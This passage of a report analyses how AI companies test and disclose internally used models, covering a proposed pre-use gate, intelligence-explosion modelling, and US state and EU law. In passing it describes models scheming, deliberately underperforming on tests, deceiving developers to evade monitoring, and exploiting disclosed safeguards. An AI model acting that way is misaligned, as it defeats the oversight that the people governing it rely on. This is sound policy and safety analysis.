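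For the other risks, even a late warning comes only if there is a release. But METR slightly overstates the problem when it writes that a test after internal use has begun does "nothing" to prevent internal misuse, because staff may go on using the model for months and the company can still restrict what they do with it.

### Are internal trials normal?

*AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an online essay, explains why an AI company might need to test a model for safety before using it internally, when companies in many industries try out unfinished products on their own premises. A carmaker can drive a faulty prototype around its own campus without endangering pedestrians elsewhere, but a laboratory working with a new pathogen has to control the conditions carefully because the pathogen could escape. The essay argues that AI is more like the pathogen, since a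 model that helps write a company's security code could weaken the barriers meant to contain it. One reader thought a test aircraft would be a better comparison. The author replied that he had wanted to convey that a breach of containment might be irreversible.

American law treats these examples differently, as Stix and colleagues found when they reviewed the rules for several dangerous products:

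- Laboratories must register with the health department before they possess certain pathogens and toxins. They have to submit plans for security, biosafety and incidents.
- Companies that want to test-market a new chemical must first persuade the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it poses no unreasonable risk. They must state the largest quantity they will make and the largest number of people they will expose.
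- Makers of new pesticides need an EPA permit before testing them, and have to supply the results of any appropriate earlier toxicity tests.
- Aircraft makers need a special certificate for experimental flights, which they may not make over densely populated areas.
- Test reactors need a construction permit and an operating licence, much as commercial reactors do.

The comparison shows that governments can regulate a product before anyone sells it. It doesn't show that they usually do, because it deliberately focuses on cases where such rules exist. The rules also vary in strictness. For example, a company researching small quantities of a new chemical does not have to notify the EPA in the usual way, but it must assess the health risks and warn the people it exposes.

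The objection was therefore right that internal trials are normal, and there was plenty of evidence for that in 2025. Whether AI models were more like prototype cars or pathogens was still largely conjecture. Internal trials can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. This is a good argument for small, closely watched trials, but not for giving a model to the whole company before testing it.

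### A gate before internal use

Apollo proposed that companies extend their frontier safety policies to internal deployment, which some had begun to do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covered significant AI agents that the company used only internally, and Anthropic's policy mentioned employees using models safely.

Under the proposal, an internal team would test each highly advanced system before staff could use it, looking in particular for scheming and the ability to evade control. Scheming gets priority because a scheming model could deliberately do badly on the other tests. The team would apply any safeguards the results showed were needed and report to a separate board, preferably one made up of outside experts. The board would decide whether the company could use the system, who could have access and for what work. It might, for example, limit how much critical code the system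 could write on its own. The team and the board would keep monitoring the system's use.

The board would also share a system card with the staff concerned and with selected government agencies before internal use. In the most serious cases, the company would agree on an emergency plan with the government and give it a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in its intended setting. The public would learn only the outlines of these arrangements, because the authors feared that more detail would intensify the race between companies. METR, by contrast, thought the public had a right to know what companies were building.

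Developers could reasonably object that such a gate would slow their research. METR needs at least a week or two to measure a model's time horizon, and a company may produce many versions of a model. Tests can also raise false alarms. In 2025, three leading developers strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, although the tests had not proved that it would. If companies applied the same standard before internal use, they might restrict useful models that were harmless.

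In reply, Apollo proposed basing the scheme on tripwires, which are test results agreed in advance that call for extra safeguards. A company would have to test its most advanced systems but could otherwise carry on as usual unless a system crossed a tripwire. Neither METR nor Apollo estimated how long the tests would delay research or how often they would raise a false alarm, so both the objection and the reply were mostly conjecture in 2025. Anthropic later showed that some testing before internal use was practical by assessing the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it.

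If AI sped up research, each week of testing would delay more progress. At twice the normal speed, a two-week test would hold up a month's worth of progress at the old pace, so companies would be most tempted to skip or rush the test when they most needed it. They could instead rely on the previous model's results and keep their safeguards strong enough for the next model, but the faster models improve, the larger the safety margin those safeguards need.

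Testing a model before internal use would also come too late to prevent some of the harm that METR described. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive and a co-author of its report, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a capable, misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". If he is right, developers need to contain and monitor a model during training and while testing whether it is safe to use.

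## 2025 to 2026: how automated research could shorten the warning

Whether AI can speed up AI research as much as Apollo's first scenario assumed depends on the strength of the software feedback loop. In this loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI without needing more chips. A strong loop would make tests on a fixed schedule less useful, because models would change more between tests.

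### How the loop works

Suppose a company has a model that can do the work of its researchers. It runs many copies, which find a better training method, cleaner data or a way to run models with less compute. The company uses these discoveries to build a successor on the chips it already owns. The successor is more capable, or the company can run more copies of it, so the next round of research goes faster. AI can also help design better chips, but those take years to reach data centres, whereas a company can use a new model for research almost immediately.

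*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or up to ten times more or fewer. It estimates that the chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. It divides that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on a benchmark of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and that no computing power goes to customers.

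In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson modelled the loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought. An intelligence explosion, in this sense, is a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The outcome depends mainly on r, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If S is software capability and I is all the research work to date, then

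S = k × Iʳ

where k is a constant. To double S, researchers have to multiply I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But if research effort rises in proportion to software, the workforce is now twice as large. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last but takes 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the next two take about 3.6 and 3.2 months. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 1.35 times as long, so the next two take about 5.4 and 7.2 months. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while progress speeds up, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also notes.

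The formula relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that AI systems do all the research, so no step has to wait for a person, and that doubling software capability doubles the workforce, which then does twice the work in the same time. It also assumes that the company never runs short of data or of chips for experiments, and that new models take no time to train. It holds r constant, although r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. A later simulation by Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, accounts for several complications, including the distance to those limits and the diminishing returns from putting more researchers to work in parallel.

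### Estimates of r

Researchers have to estimate r from the past, when people did nearly all the work. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, all of which would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last ruled out a loop that slows down.

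The true value could also lie outside the central range because of how researchers measure it. Developers' computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attributed to research may have come from the extra chips. If so, r would be lower in a company that had only the chips it already owned. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

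Chan and colleagues calculated what the central estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. They started from a doubling time of 4.5 months for gains from software alone. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result also depends on how much more a larger workforce can do at once. The averaged estimates behind the 17 months imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with the authors' remark that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. If doubling the workforce only doubled its output, as in the simpler formula, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months at the same r. If doubling the workforce raised output by 41%, the speed-up would take about 44 months. The loop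 would accelerate in all three cases, but outsiders would have very different amounts of time to notice.

### How far a fixed delay leaves outsiders behind

People outside a company learn about its models late, and how far behind they are depends on how fast the models improve:

gap = rate of progress × release lag

If capability doubles every four months and the release lag is also four months, outsiders are one doubling behind. If the doubling time falls to two months, they are two doublings behind, even though the release lag hasn't changed. A shorter doubling time also means that capability grows more during a test that takes several weeks, and more between tests run at fixed intervals.

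| Delay | Capability doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag of four months | 1 doubling (2 times) | 2 doublings (4 times) | 4 doublings (16 times) |
| Test that takes four weeks | 0.2 doublings (1.2 times) | 0.5 doublings (1.4 times) | 0.9 doublings (1.9 times) |
| Six months between tests | 1.5 doublings (2.8 times) | 3 doublings (8 times) | 6 doublings (64 times) |

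If evaluators test a company's best internal model every six months and each test takes four weeks, the model in their latest results is almost seven months old by the time the next results arrive. If capability doubles every four months, the company's best model would by then be 3.3 times as capable as the tested one, or 11 times as capable if it doubles every two months. If a model crosses a capability threshold during that gap, the company will be using it before any outsider knows it has done so.

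The four-month lag is only an illustration. For Claude Mythos Preview, the lag was about six weeks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher had climbed steeply from late July 2026, and suspected that staff had just received the model that OpenAI released in early September as GPT-6 Astra. If he was right, that lag was also about six weeks. A six-week lag puts outsiders only about a third of a doubling behind if the doubling time is four months, and about two-thirds if it is two months. The formula is therefore most worrying for models that a company holds back for much longer or never releases.

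The doublings in these examples are of software capability in the model, and the danger does not necessarily double with it. One doubling might make little difference to a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, while the next might enable it to supply a step the user was missing.

### What could damp the loop

Economists have found that several industries need ever more research to keep the same rate of progress. The estimates of r already include this effect, but r could fall further if AI systems are good only at the easier discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging fruit. Progress would jump when a company first used such agents, then slow again.

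A METR experiment gives this idea some support. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants' 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, much of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The models started from a program people had already heavily optimised, so the easy gains were gone. Skill at speeding up a small model's training also may not reflect skill at research on large ones.

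Tasks that AI cannot do could also hold research back. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system with two necessary processes that each use half of its compute. If AI improved only one of them, even reducing that process's compute use to zero would only double the system's overall efficiency. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the neglected part becomes the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues think companies could escape such bottlenecks by automating the remaining tasks fast enough, but they found no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

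Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. A large training run can last three months or more, however many AI researchers a company has. The company could avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model with fine-tuning and better tools. This would produce many variants of one model, and a test of the original would be weak evidence about the latest one.

Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Models can generate their own training material in mathematics and programming, and to some extent in AI research, because a computer can check the answers. Biology often requires laboratory work, which is slower and more expensive. The loop might therefore improve a model's research skills much faster than its knowledge of biology, in which case a biology test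 would show little of the acceleration.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

The argument over computing power is the most developed of these, because testing new AI ideas takes so much of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other preparatory work, and only 10% on final training runs. If AI suddenly gave the company millions of researchers, they would all have to share the same chips.

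If labour and compute are good substitutes, a large AI workforce could get by with fewer chips by designing better experiments and learning more from each one. If they are strong complements, each experiment needs a certain amount of both, and extra researchers would mostly wait for compute. In that case, the loop could stall even if r is well above 1 on past data, because past researchers usually got more chips as their numbers grew.

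In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question by comparing changes in the relative prices of labour and compute with changes in how much of each AI companies used. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive.

The disagreement is about how large researchers' experiments need to be. If useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove the obstacle, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and the final runs in the same proportion. But researchers can sometimes predict from very small trials how a method will perform at full size, and a large AI workforce might get better at this. Chan and colleagues say that existing data cannot show which view is right.

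The history of algorithms also supports two interpretations. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs but only about 1.5-fold in small ones. A pessimist about the loop can conclude that better algorithms work only when developers also have more chips, so progress would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected to keep getting more chips. AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for different methods.

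A company could answer the question with an experiment that randomly assigns its teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper version in which AI does the work instead of people. Companies could also ask their research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both, which would be cheaper still. All three methods need the companies' cooperation.

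### What assessments in 2026 concluded

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research in July 2025, with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following January. The participants agreed on much about the present situation, including that AI companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. An employee of one company said he had used internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models.

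Participants with strong views about what would follow mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards almost complete automation, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Some observers think the use of AI in research looks like the start of a self-improvement loop. Others compare it to the change from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers more productive without causing runaway progress.

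The groups started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each could interpret the same evidence as support for its own view. For example, if a company reports that AI writes twice as much of its code as a year ago, someone who thinks engineering limits progress will expect an acceleration, while someone who thinks the limit is good judgement about what to try will see the change as merely convenient. Toner and colleagues therefore doubted that new data would settle the dispute, and thought it might be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. There was still broad agreement that such an explosion was possible and worth preparing for. They worried most about research accelerating in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until its systems began to act in the outside world.

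Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop's strength. They looked for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no more people or chips. In their model this happens if

(return to research) × (research gain from better AI) × (AI gain from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. It differs from r because it counts computing power as part of research effort. The paper assumed that both had been tripling every year, which makes the return 1. For the third term, it used data on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a doubling of algorithmic efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%, because each doubling of efficiency would roughly double research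 effort.

Recent experience suggests a smaller gain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At the start of roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers got little measurable benefit from AI, and by the end they reported that it made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, and the paper considers the engineers' figure very likely too high. It concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

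This conclusion is fragile. The threefold yearly gain in algorithms comes from a 2024 study, and the paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold. Using tenfold in the same calculation lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain from the latest models may be larger. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, called the calibration "very loose" in a METR note (2026) and wrote that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

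Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills than overall. AI might improve quickly at mathematics, programming and finding efficient algorithms, where answers are easy to check, but slowly at messier work. An outside tester who relied on a broad average of benchmark scores could therefore miss the ability that mattered most to the automated research loop.

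Chan and colleagues published their assessment in September 2026. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They examined each possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion and judged that none clearly prevented one, although they had only indirect evidence for several. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is not yet strong enough, and expect the gap to keep narrowing as companies automate more of their research.

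The paper shows that people inside the leading companies take the possibility seriously, but it does not independently confirm the Forethought model. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, which relies on Cunningham and colleagues for its view of the loop's current strength. Its argument for outside scrutiny is stronger because it does not depend on a particular value of r. Estimating r properly requires knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and mostly only the companies have those figures.

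Forecasts range widely. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. The forecasting group AI Futures Project expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, judging by the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

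### A takeoff seen from outside

The Forethought formula can show what an outside tester might see if one developer fully automated its research. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes four months, and the developer releases every model four months after putting it into wide use. The value of r is 0.7 in the slow setting and 1.2 in the fast setting. The table counts doublings since automation.

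| Time since automation | Slow: best internal model | Slow: best public model | Fast: best internal model | Fast: best public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 24 months | 3.8 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 6.8 |

In the slow setting, the tester gradually catches up. The internal model is twice as capable as the public one at the start and about 1.3 times as capable after two years. Testing every six months would also become more adequate, because capability grows by only 0.6 doublings between months 18 and 24.

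In the fast setting, the internal model is about five times as capable as the public one after two years, and capability grows about tenfold in the last six months of that period. At around month 37, the formula would produce infinite progress, which is one reason not to trust its long-range projections. Long training runs or a shortage of chips could slow progress well before then.

For most of the first year, the tester would have trouble telling the settings apart. At month 12, the best public models would differ by only about a third of a doubling, which ordinary variation between releases could hide. The best internal models would already differ by a full doubling, so a tester with access to them could recognise the fast setting months sooner. If the developer stopped releasing its best models once they could do research, a tester without internal access would see public progress level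 off, much as it would if the loop had failed.

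## September 2025 to autumn 2026: what the law requires for internal models

A government without access to a company's internal models depends on what the company tells it. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers report on the risks of using their own models internally. None of these laws gives outsiders a right to test an internal model. Most of the required information reaches a state office as a summary, which can arrive three months after staff start using the model. The European Union's AI Act may also cover internal use, but its scope is disputed.

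### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models above the law's compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

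*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. When a company deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. Giving the model to the company's own staff does not count as deployment and so does not require a report.

Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack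 or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

The law leaves the choice of tests to the company. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses the risks of internal use, and how it reviews those assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must follow this framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A company can therefore comply by summarising modest assessments, if those are all it plans.

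### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law and requires companies to send the same quarterly summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Unlike in California, a company needs the office's agreement to report on a different schedule.

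Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not its models. The office can write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for more information about internal models without a new law.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. MeriTalk, citing the governor's office, reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act, too, requires quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, which go to the state's emergency management agency. From 2028, large developers must also pay for an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

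The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's main section, which covers the framework and the internal-use summaries. Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the company can make them read these on its premises and forbid notes. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit provisions do not mention testing models. An auditor could discover that the company skipped an assessment it had promised, but would find it harder to tell if an assessment had reached the wrong answer.

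California passed two auditing laws in 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered auditors from conducting "covered" audits, according to CalMatters. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defined covered audits as those that a state statute requires. SB 53 doesn't require any audits, so under that definition the registry would not lead to an audit of any AI company. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements.

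### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it will comply. These duties depend on whether a company has placed a model on the EU market, and the dispute is over whether a model used only by the company's own staff can count as placed on the market.

Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that the Act can apply to models used internally, and Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adopts this argument. The Act covers AI systems that a company "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use. A model that does real work inside a company is normally connected to tools and infrastructure, which makes it part of such a system. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble,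 treats a model as being on the market once its provider has built it into a system in service, so the Act's duties for models would apply.

There are also textual arguments against this reading. The article on the Act's scope mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market, and a recital can help interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which supports covering the most capable models.

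Companies might also invoke the Act's exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think the exemption covers models built for safety experiments, for example, but not a model that speeds up commercial development. They say the key boundaries are untested. The Act may also not apply to a model used only by staff outside the EU.

If the Act covers an internal model, the Code requires more than any of the state laws. Under Measure 7.1, a company's Model Report must describe how the model has been used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Of these rules, this comes closest to requiring a company to disclose whether AI is helping to build AI. But the Code requires a Model Report only when a company places a model on the market. A company that considers its internal model not to have been placed on the market would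 give regulators only its safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. If the company later released a successor, Measure 7.1 as worded would require it to report what the successor had been used for, but not which internal model had helped to build it.

Article 92 of the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the company's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission would have to know that an internal model exists before it could use this power.

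### Three gaps, and a circle

In January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper compared the laws of 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced in September 2025. They identified three gaps.

California and New York require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but do not define the word. It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results, so a company could treat months of daily work as a trial. The federal bill would forbid companies to deploy a model without complying with it, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban could never apply to a model used only inside the company.

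Another weakness is that the laws are written for fairly stable products. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. In February the company fine-tunes it daily, connects it to new tools and changes how staff use it. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company judged each change immaterial, it has no duty to disclose them before the next quarterly summary. The EU's Code has a similar weakness, because the company decides whether changes have "materially undermined" its earlier case for the model's safety.

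The last gap is in what regulators know. They can learn about a public product from user reports, press coverage and analysis by researchers, even if the company doesn't cooperate. An internal model produces none of these. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers an activity before demanding information about it. But to establish that a law covers an internal model, the regulator needs to know the model's training compute, capabilities and uses, which it cannot demand until it has shown that the law applies.

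The federal bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which developer to ask. Kwon and Casper think a company could run a powerful internal model for years without detection, unless an employee reported it or the company released it.

This circularity is less of a problem for the leading companies, because regulators already know who they are, and New York will publish a list of the developers that file statements. But regulators still don't know which models those companies have or how capable they are. In other industries, regulators learn such things earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before they begin testing.

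Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Alternatively, a law could apply once a company has used a set amount of compute to run a model. The first approach fits the risk better but relies on the company's own account, while the second is easier to verify but might cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

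### A model used for three months and never released

Suppose it is 2028 and all these laws are in effect. A large American developer sends the states its quarterly summaries on 1 April and 1 July. On 2 April it gives a new model to most of its researchers, who use it to help build a successor. The company retires the model on 1 July and never releases it. The model exceeds every compute threshold and causes no incident.

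| Regime | When information first arrives | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 July | A summary of the company's own risk assessment, which need not name the model or give test scores |
| New York | 1 July | The same. The public list of developers shows the company but not the model |
| Illinois | 1 July; the audit could come in spring 2029 | The same summary, then an auditor's view of whether the company followed its own framework |
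| EU, if the Act covers the model | Before internal use begins | Notice that the model has crossed the EU threshold, then a Model Report that includes its work on other models |
| EU, if it does not | Never | Nothing about this model |

The example deliberately uses unfavourable timing. If the company had introduced the model in the last week of March, the states could have heard about it within days. Because the company introduced it later, a warning in the summary could affect only the model's successor. If capability doubled every two months, the successor might by then be almost three times as capable as the retired model was when it was introduced. In California, a company that had chosen to report every six months could send its summary in October.

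The state summaries are confidential, so the public would learn nothing about the model from them, and no transparency report would ever be due. A redacted audit report in Illinois might mention the model, but the law does not require this. If the same three months had ended in November 2026, only California would have been due a summary, and the EU might have been due a report.

An incident could require the company to report sooner. If the model deceived its developer in May to get around its monitoring, and this materially increased the risk of catastrophe, the company would have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days. But if someone stole the model's weights, the state laws would count the theft itself as a reportable incident only if it led to death or injury. The EU's Code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the company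 never releases the model.

### What a useful report would contain

The state laws largely let companies decide what the summaries contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, proposes what to include. Its proposals cover any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's AI research, development or infrastructure, even if the public can use the model too. Kwon and Casper share a narrower definition with Stix and colleagues, under which a model stops counting as internally deployed once it is released, even if it keeps running the same experiments with the same permissions. SB 53 is closer to the broader definition, since it refers to internal use of a company's frontier models without requiring them to be unreleased.

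The proposed disclosures fall into four categories:

- Capabilities: how the model relates to public ones and where it surpasses them, how it scores on a few tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to it.
- Usage: which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
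- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors the model, whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the model does on tests for misalignment.
- Governance: who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. They prefer a separate document to a section in a system card, because a card for a released model could omit unrelated internal work. If a company won't disclose everything, they suggest it start with how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, its safeguards, its plans for handling worrying behaviour and the share of training changes that humans review.

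If a regulator learned promptly that an internal model was far ahead of the public ones, it could ask for tests while the model was still in use. But it would be relying on the company's word. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because their written statements would be evidence against them later. That gives companies a reason to avoid outright lies, but less reason to avoid weak tests or favourable wording.

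### The case against wider duties

Companies have good reason to keep some details of their internal models secret. For example, the share of computing power a company gives these models could reveal its research strategy or a new training run well before release, and rivals who learned of a large increase might speed up their own automated research. Charnock and colleagues would give the public only general or delayed information and share the details confidentially with regulators or trusted evaluators. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle such secrets. This would work well for companies, but the public would have to depend on a few officials.

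Disclosure could also weaken security, because a detailed description of a company's monitoring might help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore keep specific safeguards confidential but let companies publish their general methods of training models to behave well. They also argue that outside scrutiny can improve security, citing a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. Still, each office that holds such reports is another target, so the state laws restrict who may read them.

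The burden is harder to judge because Charnock and colleagues did not estimate it. They expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse existing tests and be short if little had changed. But internal models change often, and a duty to report every significant change might lead to rushed reports. If the rules defined internal deployment too broadly, they could also burden ordinary experiments.

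A duty to disclose could discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company can report less by assessing less, as long as it still follows its own framework. Requiring answers to a fixed list of questions, such as the one Charnock and colleagues propose, would reduce this incentive, but a company could still choose easy tests.

Regulators may also lack the expertise to use what they receive. In California the summaries go to an emergency services office, and in New York they will go to a financial regulator. Kwon and Casper accept that closer oversight would need technical staff and secure facilities. New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, which could help pay for that staff and those facilities. Illinois relies on private auditors, who can't have a financial interest in the company or accept payment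 that depends on the result. But the market for AI auditing is young, and California's registry may not open until 2029. Regulators could start by asking a few companies for the test data behind their summaries, which would show how much expertise they need before they take on more companies.

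## Early 2026: which of many internal models gets tested

A regulator who obtains a company's test data also needs to know which version of a model the company tested. A name such as Claude Mythos Preview covers many versions, and some are much more capable than others. Outside testers usually see only one or two of them.

### One training effort, many variants

One training effort produces a series of checkpoints of generally increasing ability, from pretraining and from each stage of reinforcement learning. The developer can fine-tune any of these checkpoints for a particular kind of work, or train a smaller and cheaper model to imitate it, which is known as distillation. It can also keep a helpful-only version that does not refuse requests.

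A model's capabilities also depend on the software around it. The developer can turn on or off its classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs. It can give the model a web browser and a way to run code, and let it write a few thousand tokens or many millions. It can also run hundreds of copies that divide up a task. Each choice multiplies the number of variants. For example, five checkpoints, each with and without refusals, with classifiers on or off, with three sets of tools and three token budgets, make 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 180 variants, not counting those in which copies work together.

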